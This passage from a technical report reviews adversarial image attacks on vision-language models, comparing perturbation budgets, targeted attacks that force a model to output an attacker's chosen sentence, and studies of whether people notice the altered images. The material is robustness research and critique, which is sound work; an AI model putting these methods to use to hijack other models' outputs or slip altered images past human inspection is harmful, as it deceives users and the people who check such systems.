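|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

One PGD run at 3.0 did slightly more damage than 100 runs at 2.0. For this kind of classifier, raising the budget by half had about the same effect as using a hundred times the computation. Digits are a favourable case, however, because gradient masking made PGD unusually inefficient, and a larger budget also lets attacks succeed on images where no search could have succeeded within the smaller one.

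Average query counts can mislead in the opposite direction because they include only successful attacks, and a larger budget adds successes on difficult images that take many queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared attacks on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 5. Square Attack averaged 616 queries on ResNet-50, but only 287 on the images where two weaker attacks also succeeded.

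Researchers with full access to the model often run a fixed number of steps whatever the budget, so a larger budget doesn't reduce the computation. Mei and colleagues got slightly more damage from 50 steps at 8/255 than from 100 steps at 4/255, but 50 steps did about as well as 100 anyway, so the larger budget may have contributed little. If the step size stays the same, a larger budget can increase the computation, as it did for Cui and colleagues, who doubled the number of steps when they raised ε from 8/255 to 51/255. A fair test would stop each search at its first success and compare the number of steps at several budgets, using only images on which the attack succeeds at every budget.

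## How success grows with the budget under full access

The worst loss that an attacker can cause on an image never falls as the perturbation budget grows. Let L*(ε) be the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget produces:

**L*(ε) = max L(x + δ, p, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε**

The attacker can always reuse the best perturbation from a smaller budget, so L*(8/255) is at least as high as L*(4/255). In a targeted attack, the lowest achievable loss on the chosen reply likewise never rises as the budget grows. This argument holds for any model and any norm, and it applies to the attack's success as well as its loss.

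Measured success can still level off or dip, because in practice a search with a larger budget may end at a worse image. An attacker can prevent this by starting the larger search from the result of the smaller one and keeping whichever image scores better on the success criterion.

Even with a perfect search, the success rate could dip as the budget grows, because the search maximises the loss while researchers score the text. Suppose the reference answer is "bike" and the scoring also accepts "bicycle". At 4/255, the worst perturbation might make the model answer "dog". At 8/255, a different perturbation might reduce the probability of "bike" further by making the model answer "bicycle", which raises the loss but makes the attack fail.

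### Captions under a weaker and a stronger search

Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different vision encoders and attacked each with full access. Their basic attack runs 100 steps of Auto-PGD at half precision, with one correct caption or answer as the reference. Their stronger attack, an ensemble of searches, uses several correct captions or answers. It drops the images whose score has fallen below a threshold and attacks the rest again at single precision. The table gives CIDEr scores on 500 COCO images. All the encoders except CLIP were trained on attacked images.

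| Vision encoder | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (standard) | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 15.0 |
| AdvXL-G | 108.4 | 95.5 | 72.2 | 45.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |

With the standard encoder, the basic attack removes 89% of the score at 4/255, so doubling the budget to 8/255 can remove little more. AdvXLCLIP-H loses 11% of its score at 4/255 and 28% at 8/255, where the score is still falling steeply. A budget range that is informative for one model can therefore be far too high for another.

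Switching to the ensemble attack lowers scores more than doubling the budget does. For FARE, doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers the score by 18.7 points, and switching from the basic attack to the ensemble at 8/255 lowers it by another 30.6. For AdvXLCLIP-H, the drops are 21.9 and 30.6. Testing with only the basic attack would overstate FARE's robustness at 8/255, where it keeps nearly half of its captioning ability under that attack but about a sixth under the ensemble.

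A more direct test gives the stronger search the smaller budget. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) covers many of the same encoders, in models with slightly different fine-tuning, and includes ensemble results at 2/255 and 4/255:

| Vision encoder | Basic search, 8/255 | Ensemble, 4/255 | Ensemble, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8.4 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| FARE | 46.7 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| AdvXL-H | 72.7 | 73.6 | 88.7 |
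| AdvXL-G | 75.6 | 76.6 | 89.7 |

On CLIP, the ensemble did more damage at 2/255 than the basic search did at 8/255. On FARE, switching from the basic search to the ensemble increased the damage about as much as multiplying ε by between two and four, and on the two AdvXL encoders, about as much as doubling it. Results from two papers that both report "8/255" but use different searches can therefore differ as much as results from papers with different budgets.

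The ensemble changes the reference texts, the precision and the amount of computation all at once, so these results don't show which change caused the effect. Doubling the budget can also have a larger effect than using the ensemble. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, the accuracy of a model with the smaller AdvXLCLIP-L encoder falls from 43.0% to 32.5% when the budget doubles, and then to 25.9% under the ensemble.

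### Plateaus that a better search removes

Question answering has the clearest false plateau, where accuracy stops falling only because the attack is too weak. On VQAv2, the basic search left LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder at 34.7% accuracy at 2/255, 34.8% at 4/255 and 33.8% at 8/255. The ensemble in *Robust-LLaVA* reduced accuracy with the same encoder to 4.3%, 0.5% and 0% at the same budgets.

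The single reference answer is a likely reason. A search that only lowers the probability of "bike" can still leave the model answering "bicycle", and a larger budget doesn't help because the search already achieves its objective. The VEAttack plateau in the previous section also came from the search's objective. However, in a table testing how well attacks carry over between encoders, Malik and colleagues list 33.4% and 32.8% for CLIP on VQAv2, under what the caption calls the ensemble attack. The paper gives no explanation, but perhaps a transfer test keeps one altered image per question, whereas the ensemble counts a question as lost if any of its searches succeeds.

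Small dips in attack success are easier to dismiss. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, accuracy with the CLIP encoder rose from 6.2% at 4/255 to 6.5% at 8/255. On 500 questions, that is fewer than two more correct answers. The ensemble left no correct answers.

Other plateaus are real, because the score has reached its floor. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, measured this floor for captions by randomly swapping the human captions of 1,000 COCO images, which gave an average CIDEr score of 3.0. They then attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with a CLIP encoder, using 500 steps of Auto-PGD. Its score fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255, no better than the swapped captions.

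LLaVA's score of 1.6 under the ensemble is in the same range. Below about 3, further drops in the score mean little. For a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder, most of the drop occurs at budgets below 1/255, the smallest change an image file can store.

### Why a chosen reply needs more

Schlarmann and Hein also ran targeted attacks, which count as successful only if the reply contains the attacker's whole sentence. With the budget fixed at 1/255, they varied the number of steps on 100 COCO images:

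| Steps | CIDEr score, untargeted | Success rate, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

After ten steps, the captions were already poor, but no targeted attack had succeeded. At the same budget, 83% of targeted attacks succeeded when the search ran long enough, so a study that stopped at ten steps would have wrongly reported complete resistance to them.

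A larger budget can replace some of the computation an attack needs. With 500 steps, a four-word target sentence appeared in 51.7% of replies at 1/255 and in all of them at 4/255. An eight-word sentence appeared in 4.0% of replies at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255.

The linear approximation from earlier in the report suggests why longer target sentences need a larger budget. To get a wrong caption, the attacker only has to push one margin below zero, and any of thousands of other tokens may replace the right one. A chosen sentence of l tokens is harder to get because a single perturbation has to make every one of those tokens the model's first choice. If the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions and their margins are equal, the attacker needs about √l times the budget for one token, so sixteen tokens would need about four times as much.

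That is probably an overestimate, because once the first words of a stock phrase are in place, a language model is likely to produce the rest with little help from the perturbation. The two sentences that Schlarmann and Hein tried differ in content as well as length, so they are only a loose check on the formula.

Success also depends on how many pixels the attacker can alter. OpenFlamingo can take example images alongside the one it has to describe. With four examples and a budget of 1/255, attacks using the four-word sentence succeeded in 53.2% of cases when the attacker altered only the main image and in 86.0% when the attacker altered all five. Altering all five gives the attacker five times as many values to change under the same L∞ budget.

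At 4/255, an attack also works without many of its pixel changes, whereas near the smallest budget that works it needs almost all of them. Schlarmann and Hein deleted the smallest 40% of the changes in each untargeted perturbation. The COCO score went back up from 9.6 to 25.0 for attacks at 1/255, but only from 1.7 to 3.7 for attacks at 4/255.

### Ten thousand steps against robust encoders

Malik and colleagues ran each targeted attack for 10,000 steps, on 25 COCO images with three target captions per image. Nearly every attempt succeeded against the standard CLIP encoder. They describe FARE as partly resistant at the lower budget and largely broken at 8/255, while the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attack at both budgets and still captioned well.

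*Robust-LLaVA* uses the same protocol and gives success rates over the 75 attempts:

| Vision encoder | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | CIDEr score after the attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| FARE | 0% | 0% | 12% | 53.9 |
| Sim-CLIP | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 71.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 0% | 0% | 0% | 109.6 |

Twelve per cent is hard to reconcile with "largely broken". Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for images of 336 × 336 pixels instead of 224 × 224, which gives an attacker more than twice as many values to change at the same ε. This may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

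Zero successes in 75 attempts is not enough to establish *Robust-LLaVA*'s claim that AdvXL-G is "completely robust" to these attacks. Even if the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and the attempts share 25 images. The result also covers only one kind of search. The basic untargeted attack, with a hundredth of the steps, lowered the same encoder's captioning score from 110.4 to 75.6 at the same budget, and the ensemble lowered it to 47.1.

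Targeted success rates also don't count attacks that damage the caption without producing the attacker's sentence, as FARE's row shows. At 8/255, the attacker's sentence appeared in only 12% of the replies, but the average caption score was 53.9, down from 93.7 at 2/255.

### Can an image steer every word?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, argue that a small perturbation can control each token of a reply, and that images are a weaker point than text. Their attack maximises the probability of the whole target text, which is a product with one factor per token:

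**P(target) = P(t₁ | image, prompt) × P(t₂ | image, prompt, t₁) × …**

The image appears in every factor, so a single perturbation can influence all of them. Ordinary PGD failed to produce exact replies on LLaVA in the first tests. The full version replaces it with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and uses a smooth function to keep each pixel value within its limits, which removes the need for a projection step. On Phi3, the version without either change succeeded in 71% of attempts and the full version in 96%.

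Success ranged from 78% to 100% across four open models and five prompts, with ten images and ten target texts for each prompt. The results for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical on four of the five prompts, which could be coincidence or a copying error. Even if one model's results are discounted, the experiments are good evidence that an attacker with full access can elicit long, exact replies. Wang and colleagues add that the attack is harder with longer target texts.

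Success grew with the budget in some of the tasks tested but not in others. In one task, the attack succeeded if the model denied that an object in the picture was there. In another, the target was a random string of tokens, and a judge counted any reply unrelated to the prompt as a success.

| Model | Denial, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Random tokens, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
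| LLaVA | 100.0% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 86.5% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.4% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| Phi3 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 78.3% | 87.4% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 84.2% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

A budget of 4/255 is already enough to force a denial, which can depend on a single word. On LLaVA, the attack's success rate falls from 100% to 97.3% as the budget grows. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the drop must come from the search or from the judge, GPT-4o, and not from the model. Random strings are harder to force, and larger budgets help there.

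The theoretical half of the paper is much weaker. Wang and colleagues compare certified radii for images and text. Their image radius comes from a known result about models that average their predictions over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of size σ. If the top token has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the radius is

**R_image = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))**

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For text, they use a different noise on the word vectors, with a parameter ω between 0 and 1, and obtain

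**R_text = max{ log(p_A/p_B)/(2ω), −log(1 − p_A + p_B)/ω }**

They conclude that the image radius is always the smaller one, as long as the text encoder does not stretch distances, and that the output is therefore more sensitive to images.

But the comparison between the image and text radii depends on the units. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and ω = 1, the text radius is 1.61. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, the image radius is 0.32, which is smaller than the text radius, as claimed. On the 0–255 scale, the same noise has σ = 63.75 and the image radius is 81.7, so the inequality reverses even though the model and the image are the same. The proof in the longer version of *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* assumes that the image noise and the text noise are at the same level, but this assumption has no meaning because pixels and word vectors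 have no common scale.

A certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A small radius may mean that the model is fragile or that the proof is loose, so comparing two radii does not show which of the true distances is shorter. The formulas apply to models that average over noise, which the attacked models do not. The radii use the L1 norm, whereas the attacks use L∞ budgets. A change of 8/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 image has an L1 norm of about 4,700, so a radius of 0.32 is far too small to cover it. The analysis covers only the first token of the reply.

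Wang and colleagues also replaced words in the prompt with synonyms and added random noise to the image, and the noise changed the output probabilities more. This comparison has the same problem with scale, since more noise or stranger synonyms could change the result. Synonyms are also a mild test because they are supposed to preserve meaning. The better argument for the weakness of images is that gradients can guide changes to every pixel but not to every possible word. The success rates support this argument without the corollary.

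### Four models at larger budgets

If exact sentences are possible at 16/255 or less, low targeted success at larger budgets needs an explanation. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models at budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, or about 13, 26 and 51 out of 255. Their search ran for 50 steps and used only the vision encoder. The untargeted version moved the encoder's output away from that of the original image, while the targeted version moved it towards that of a second, randomly chosen image. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and a small language model judged whether two one-sentence descriptions had the same meaning.

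| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Targeted, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 97.7% | 97.5% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The untargeted success rates could hardly rise with the budget, because even the smallest budget was larger than most attacks on undefended models need. Budgets of 1/255 to 4/255 would have shown the differences between the four models more clearly.

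The dip in Granite's targeted success rate at 0.20 is within the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about two points. FastVLM's untargeted success rate falls from 99.8% to 99.4%, or about four images in a thousand. This drop is several times the variation between runs, and it must come from the search or the judge.

The targeted success rates differ far more, and those for Phi-3.5 are unusually low. Zini and colleagues call the model "highly robust" and suggest studying its architecture, but a weak search for perturbations seems the likelier explanation.

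Phi-3.5's success rate does not rise when the budget quadruples, and it may not reflect the attack. About 120 of the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories are dog breeds, so roughly 1.4% of random pairs would be two dogs, and a lenient judge might accept a description of one as matching the other. A few more pairs of birds or cars would bring the total to around 2% with no attack. Untargeted attacks made the same model fail in at least 93% of attempts, so its encoder is not hard to disturb.

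Its close relative Phi3 produced the attacker's text in 78% to 96% of attempts under Wang and colleagues' attack, at budgets up to 16/255. That attack worked through the whole model and targeted a sentence. Zini and colleagues had a stricter goal in one respect, because they tried to reproduce the encoder's entire output for another image, although many other outputs would presumably lead to an acceptable description.

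Step size alone could produce such a result. When Wang and colleagues varied only the learning rate of their search on Phi3, success rose from 10% at 0.001 to 46% at 0.01 and 91% at 0.3. Zini and colleagues do not state their step size. Their text describes steps along the sign of the gradient, but their printed algorithm multiplies the step size by the raw gradient, which can be tiny and differ greatly in size between encoders. If the search on Phi-3.5 never changed a pixel by as much as 0.05, all three budgets would amount to the same attack, which would explain the flat row.

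There is some evidence that Phi-3.5 is robust. The same procedure reached 47% success on Granite, so the attack can work, and the four repeated runs on Phi-3.5 agreed closely. But repeating a search with the same settings only tests whether its results are consistent, so the agreement doesn't show that the search was strong.

A few checks would settle most of this. The easiest is to have the judge compare descriptions of the unaltered source images with descriptions of their targets, which gives the success rate without an attack. Another is to record the largest pixel change the search made. This would show whether the search reached its limit, since reaching 0.20 in 50 steps takes steps of at least 0.004, or about one grey level.

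The most informative check is to run the attack with a budget of 1. A budget that large allows the perturbation to turn the original image into the target photograph, which reproduces the encoder's target output exactly, so a working search should succeed almost every time. If the success rate is still 2%, the fault is in the search or in how the researchers connected it to the model. If the rate is high, the next step is to return to a budget of 0.05 with thousands of steps, several step sizes and a loss on the target text computed through the whole model. A rate that stayed near the judge's baseline after those changes would be good evidence that Phi-3.5 resists targeted attacks.

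## What people can see at each budget

Papers on adversarial attacks often call their perturbations "imperceptible". The word can stand for any of four claims:

- a person who compares the altered image with the original sees no difference;
- a person who sees only the altered image doesn't notice any tampering;
- the image still shows the same thing, so the right answer to a question about it hasn't changed;
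- a similarity score rates the two images as close.

Evidence that people can tell two images apart is often poor evidence that they would suspect the altered one on its own, or that its content has changed. If someone brightens a whole photograph by 16 levels, a viewer with both versions sees the difference at once, but a viewer with only the brighter one has no reason to suspect anything. Both versions show the same scene.

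### Comparing an image with its original

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed crowd workers pairs of ImageNet photographs. Each image appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them, and workers answered "same" or "different". With L∞ attacks, workers answered "different" for 7% of pairs at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255.

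They also answered "different" for 4.1% of pairs in which the two images were identical. If workers who see no difference give that answer at a rate f, and r is the total share of "different" answers, the share who really saw a difference is

**(r − f) / (1 − f)**

This gives about 3%, 7% and 36% at the three budgets.

The blank screen makes the test hard. When two versions of a picture alternate without a gap, the pixels that differ seem to flicker, which makes them easy to notice. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, used flicker to find the weakest distortion that 12 participants could detect in a laboratory. On average, the participants first noticed random noise at a root-mean-square change of about 2.2 pixel levels. An attack that changes every value by 4 levels is nearly twice as strong by this measure, so flicker would probably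 reveal many of the changes at 4/255 that Laidlaw's workers missed.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a perturbation meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face from a few photographs. In its user study, 26 volunteers looked at the original and altered photographs side by side and tried to pick out the altered one, making 780 judgements at each budget. They did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 88.3% of the time at 16/255. Even if the judgements were independent, the margin of error near 50% would be about 3.5 points, so some volunteers may have been slightly able to see the change at 4/255.

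Detection rates also depend on which answers viewers can give. *IAP* (2025) describes a patch attack that chooses the patch's location and content to make it less visible. Its 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. They looked at pairs of one clean and one altered image and could answer "left", "right", "both clean" or "both altered". They identified 94.5% of ordinary patches but only 4.2% of the less visible ones. The 4.2% shows that these viewers seldom felt sure enough to pick one image. It doesn't measure how well people would do if they had to choose between left and right, since guessing would then get half of the pairs right.

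### Spotting an altered image on its own

People who show a picture to a model usually have no original to compare it with. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to judge bird photographs one at a time as altered or unaltered. The participants almost always missed changes of 1/255. They recognised most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

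At first sight this is odd. Laidlaw's workers saw the original as well, and they caught only 39% of changes at 8/255. But the two tasks differ in several ways that favour Redgrave and Czajka's participants:

- Before they started, the participants saw an unaltered image next to one altered at 8/255, and another next to one altered at 1/255. They knew what kind of noise to look for.
- Each participant judged ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four altered, and could compare the versions from memory.
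- Laidlaw's workers had one second per image, while Redgrave and Czajka mention no time limit.
- Birds often appear against sky or water, where noise is easy to see.

A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that people call altered. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity,

**d′ = Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)**

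where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A detection rate of 80% gives a d′ of 2.1 if people raise false alarms on 10% of clean images, but only 1.1 if they do so on 40%. Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate without stating the number in their text. It was presumably low, because people rarely called images altered at 1/255, and clean images should look no more suspicious than those.

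A forced choice between two images largely avoids this problem, since people can't raise their score by calling everything altered. The 88.3% for faces at 16/255 corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7. In a one-image task, unbiased viewers with that sensitivity would detect 80% of altered images and wrongly flag 20% of clean ones.

A newer study, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), found lower rates. People identified 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. When the study compared several attacks at the same budget, people flagged from about 30% to 84% of the altered images, depending on the attack. Changing the attack therefore affected visibility far more than halving the budget did.

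| Study | Task | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Same or different, one second per image | 7% | 11% | 39% | not tested |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | Pick the altered face | not tested | chance (50%) | not listed | 88.3% |
| Redgrave and Czajka | Altered or not, after seeing examples | not listed | more than half | over 80% | not tested |
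| Zhao and colleagues | Identify altered images | not listed | not listed | 27.4% | 42% |

Better study designs would remove some of the uncertainty. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, each participant rates how modified 106 images look. Because the images are assigned at random, a participant may never see two versions of the same picture. Six of the images are attention checks. Three are heavily corrupted, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Without such checks, people who click at random make large changes look less visible and small ones more visible than they are. If a fifth of participants answer at random, a true detection rate of 90% appears as 82%, and a true false-alarm rate of 5% appears as 14%.

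Participants in all these studies knew they were looking for altered images. Someone asking a model about a picture is thinking about its content and would presumably notice less. The detection rate of over 80% at 8/255 is therefore a better estimate for a trained inspector than for an ordinary user.

### Whether the picture still shows the same thing

If a model changes its answer after an attack, the new answer is an error only if the original one is still correct. At a budget of 8/255, the original answer nearly always stays correct for a question such as "What animal is this?", but it may not for a question about fine detail. Suppose a document has grey text 14 levels darker than its background. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the text by 7 levels and lower the background by 7, which removes the text entirely, so a model that then fails to read it has not made an error. In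 general, a budget of ε can erase any pattern with a contrast of up to 2ε, or draw a new one of that contrast on a plain surface.

Perturbations can also influence what people see. Qin and colleagues and Fort had reported signs of this informally. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later tested the effect with controls in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023).

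In their first experiment, 38 people glimpsed photographs altered by up to 32 levels and chose between two labels, such as "dog" and "cat". The perturbation pushed neural networks towards the wrong label. People chose the wrong label 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the same perturbation was upside down. Flipping the perturbation keeps its size the same but removes most of its effect on networks. Part of the difference may be because the noise covered details that people needed, since they still made more errors (13.5% against 8.9%) in a version without a time limit.

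Three further experiments, with nearly 400 participants each, used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and no time limit. People saw two altered versions of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. One version had a perturbation that raised the networks' score for that class. Depending on the experiment, the other had a perturbation that lowered the score, a mirrored copy of the first perturbation, or a perturbation aimed at a different class. People picked the version with the raised score about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias grew with the budget.

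*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images, and that the agreement depended on which images and answers the researchers offered. It fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for these choices. The later experiments address much of this concern. In the experiment with two target classes, participants judged the same kind of pair for both classes in alternating blocks, so a general preference for one image could not explain the result.

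The effect is real but small. A photograph of a bus still looks like a bus, and people who choose the "more cat-like" version 55% of the time are nearly guessing. But the finding counts against the claim that people can see no difference. People would choose at random if they got no information from the perturbation, so some of it must reach human vision, perhaps without their being aware of it. The 3 to 7 points are averages over all four budgets, so they don't establish an effect at 2/255 alone.

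### What similarity scores measure

Testing people is slow and costly, so many papers report a score instead. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the average squared change. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

**PSNR = −10·log₁₀(average of δᵢ²)**

in decibels (dB), and a higher number means a closer match. If every value moves by the full budget, the average is ε² and the PSNR is −20·log₁₀(ε). This gives 30.07 dB at 8/255 and 24.05 dB at 16/255. Each doubling of ε lowers the PSNR by 6.02 dB. These are the lowest scores that each budget allows, and a real attack scores somewhat higher because some values don't reach the limit.

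PSNR is the L2 norm in another form, so it doesn't depend on where the changes are. Changing a quarter of the values by 16 levels gives the same 30.07 dB as changing all of them by 8.

SSIM compares small windows of the two images. If the windows have mean values μₓ and μᵧ, variances σₓ² and σᵧ², and covariance σₓᵧ, then

**SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]**

The terms with means compare brightness, and the terms with variances compare contrast and pattern. On the 0–255 scale, the constants are usually c₁ = 6.5 and c₂ = 58.5. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Brightening a mid-grey area by 16 levels gives an SSIM of 0.99, although the PSNR is only 24.05 dB. Noise of plus or minus 16 levels has the same PSNR but usually a much lower SSIM.

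LPIPS compares what a neural network computes from the two images. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues used, an image classifier processes each image, and the features at every position in selected layers are scaled to length 1. Dividing by the square root of each layer's size and joining the layers gives one long vector φ(x), and

**LPIPS(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂**

A lower LPIPS value means a closer match. The original version of LPIPS weights its features to fit human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights, so their values can't be compared with the original's.

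They also compared several scores with their workers' answers. LPIPS computed with AlexNet had the closest match, with a correlation of 0.94 to the share of "different" answers. Even LPIPS from an untrained network did better than the L2 norm. The correlation was calculated from averages for seven kinds of attack at three sizes each, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change in a particular image.

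The clearest figures across budgets come from Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, a set of 216,000 altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. The table adds the lowest possible PSNR at each budget to their average scores:

| Budget | Lowest possible PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 30.07 dB | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 24.05 dB | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 18.03 dB | 0.47 | 0.40 |

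Eddoubi and colleagues avoid calling any of these perturbations imperceptible. They argue that a low LPIPS shows that the measured distortion is small, but doesn't show that people can't see it. LPIPS also varies widely between images. At 8/255, its average is 0.09 and its standard deviation is 0.07.

Everyday changes to an image give these numbers some scale. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, compared perturbations at 8/255 with two harmless operations:

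| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Saving as a high-quality JPEG (quality 95) | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Perturbation at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

They describe the perturbation as comparable to the small crop on LPIPS and gentler on SSIM, though visible in a minority of images on close inspection. The comparison with the crop is weaker evidence than it seems that people will miss the perturbation. SSIM compares windows at the same position, so a shift of a pixel or two misaligns edges and textures and lowers the score sharply. Someone who sees only the cropped photograph notices nothing wrong, whereas noise on a plain wall can look like damage. The comparison with JPEG is more informative because JPEG saving leaves everything in place, and the perturbation's LPIPS is about eleven times that of JPEG saving.

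### Why flat areas show more

A change of 8 levels is easier to see on a clear sky than on grass. Grass already varies from pixel to pixel, so the added noise is harder to tell apart from the texture, an effect called masking. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found that their attack left visible noise under a single high limit, and they attributed this to flat areas.

The SSIM formula captures some of this. Suppose noise moves each pixel in a window up or down by 8 levels, independently of the picture, so its variance is 64. In a perfectly flat window, σₓ² and σₓᵧ are zero, and the score is 58.5 / (64 + 58.5), or 0.48. In a window of grass whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 40 levels, the score is 0.98. Doubling the noise to 16 levels lowers the score to 0.19 in the flat window but only to 0.93 in the grass. By this measure, noise of 16/255 on grass is far less visible than noise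 of 8/255 on sky.

Attacks also differ in how they use the same budget. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks on street scenes, both limited to 8/255. One has 7.7 times the LPIPS of the other, which the paper attributes to the share of pixels changed, 99.3% against 61.3%. That can't be the whole explanation, since 99.3% is only 1.6 times 61.3%. The pattern of the changes and their size at each pixel presumably matter too. Such differences could explain why people flagged from 30% to 84% of images at one budget in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

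### Limiting visibility directly

An attacker or researcher can replace the limit on pixel values with a limit on LPIPS. This makes the search harder because the allowed images no longer form a simple box or ball. Laidlaw and colleagues developed two methods for this search.

The first adapts PGD. For a small step δ, the change in LPIPS is about ‖Jδ‖₂, where J is a matrix of how much each feature changes when each pixel value changes. For a given small amount of LPIPS, the step that raises the loss most is proportional to

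**(JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L**

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Compared with the plain gradient, this puts more of the change in directions that LPIPS barely registers. The matrix is too large to invert, so the search approximates the result in five rounds of a standard method for linear equations. It then moves the image back inside the LPIPS limit. Each step takes roughly a dozen forward passes, compared with one for ordinary PGD.

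The second method lets the search exceed the limit at a price. It maximises

**L − λ·max(0, LPIPS − ε)**

and multiplies λ by ten whenever the result is outside the limit, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside after that, a final correction brings it back.

The next table compares these searches with ordinary ones. "Different" is the share of pairs in which workers reported a difference, and each success rate is for attacks on a classifier trained to resist that type of attack.

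| Search and limit | "Different" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |
| LPIPS 0.5, adapted PGD | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPIPS 1.0, adapted PGD | 25% | 91.8% |
| LPIPS 0.25, penalty | 14% | 76.5% |
| LPIPS 0.5, penalty | 27% | 98.4% |

The LPIPS searches succeed much more often than the L∞ attacks at similar visibility. Some of the gap may come from the defences, because each attack faced a different classifier and training may work better against L∞ changes than against LPIPS changes.

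LPIPS also has a weakness as a limit. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, workers noticed 27% of the changes from the penalty search but only 9% of those from the adapted PGD. The adapted PGD may have stayed further below the limit, or a stronger search may find changes that people can see but the network behind LPIPS underrates. Any score computed by a neural network can underrate some visible changes, and an attacker who optimises against the score will tend to find them.

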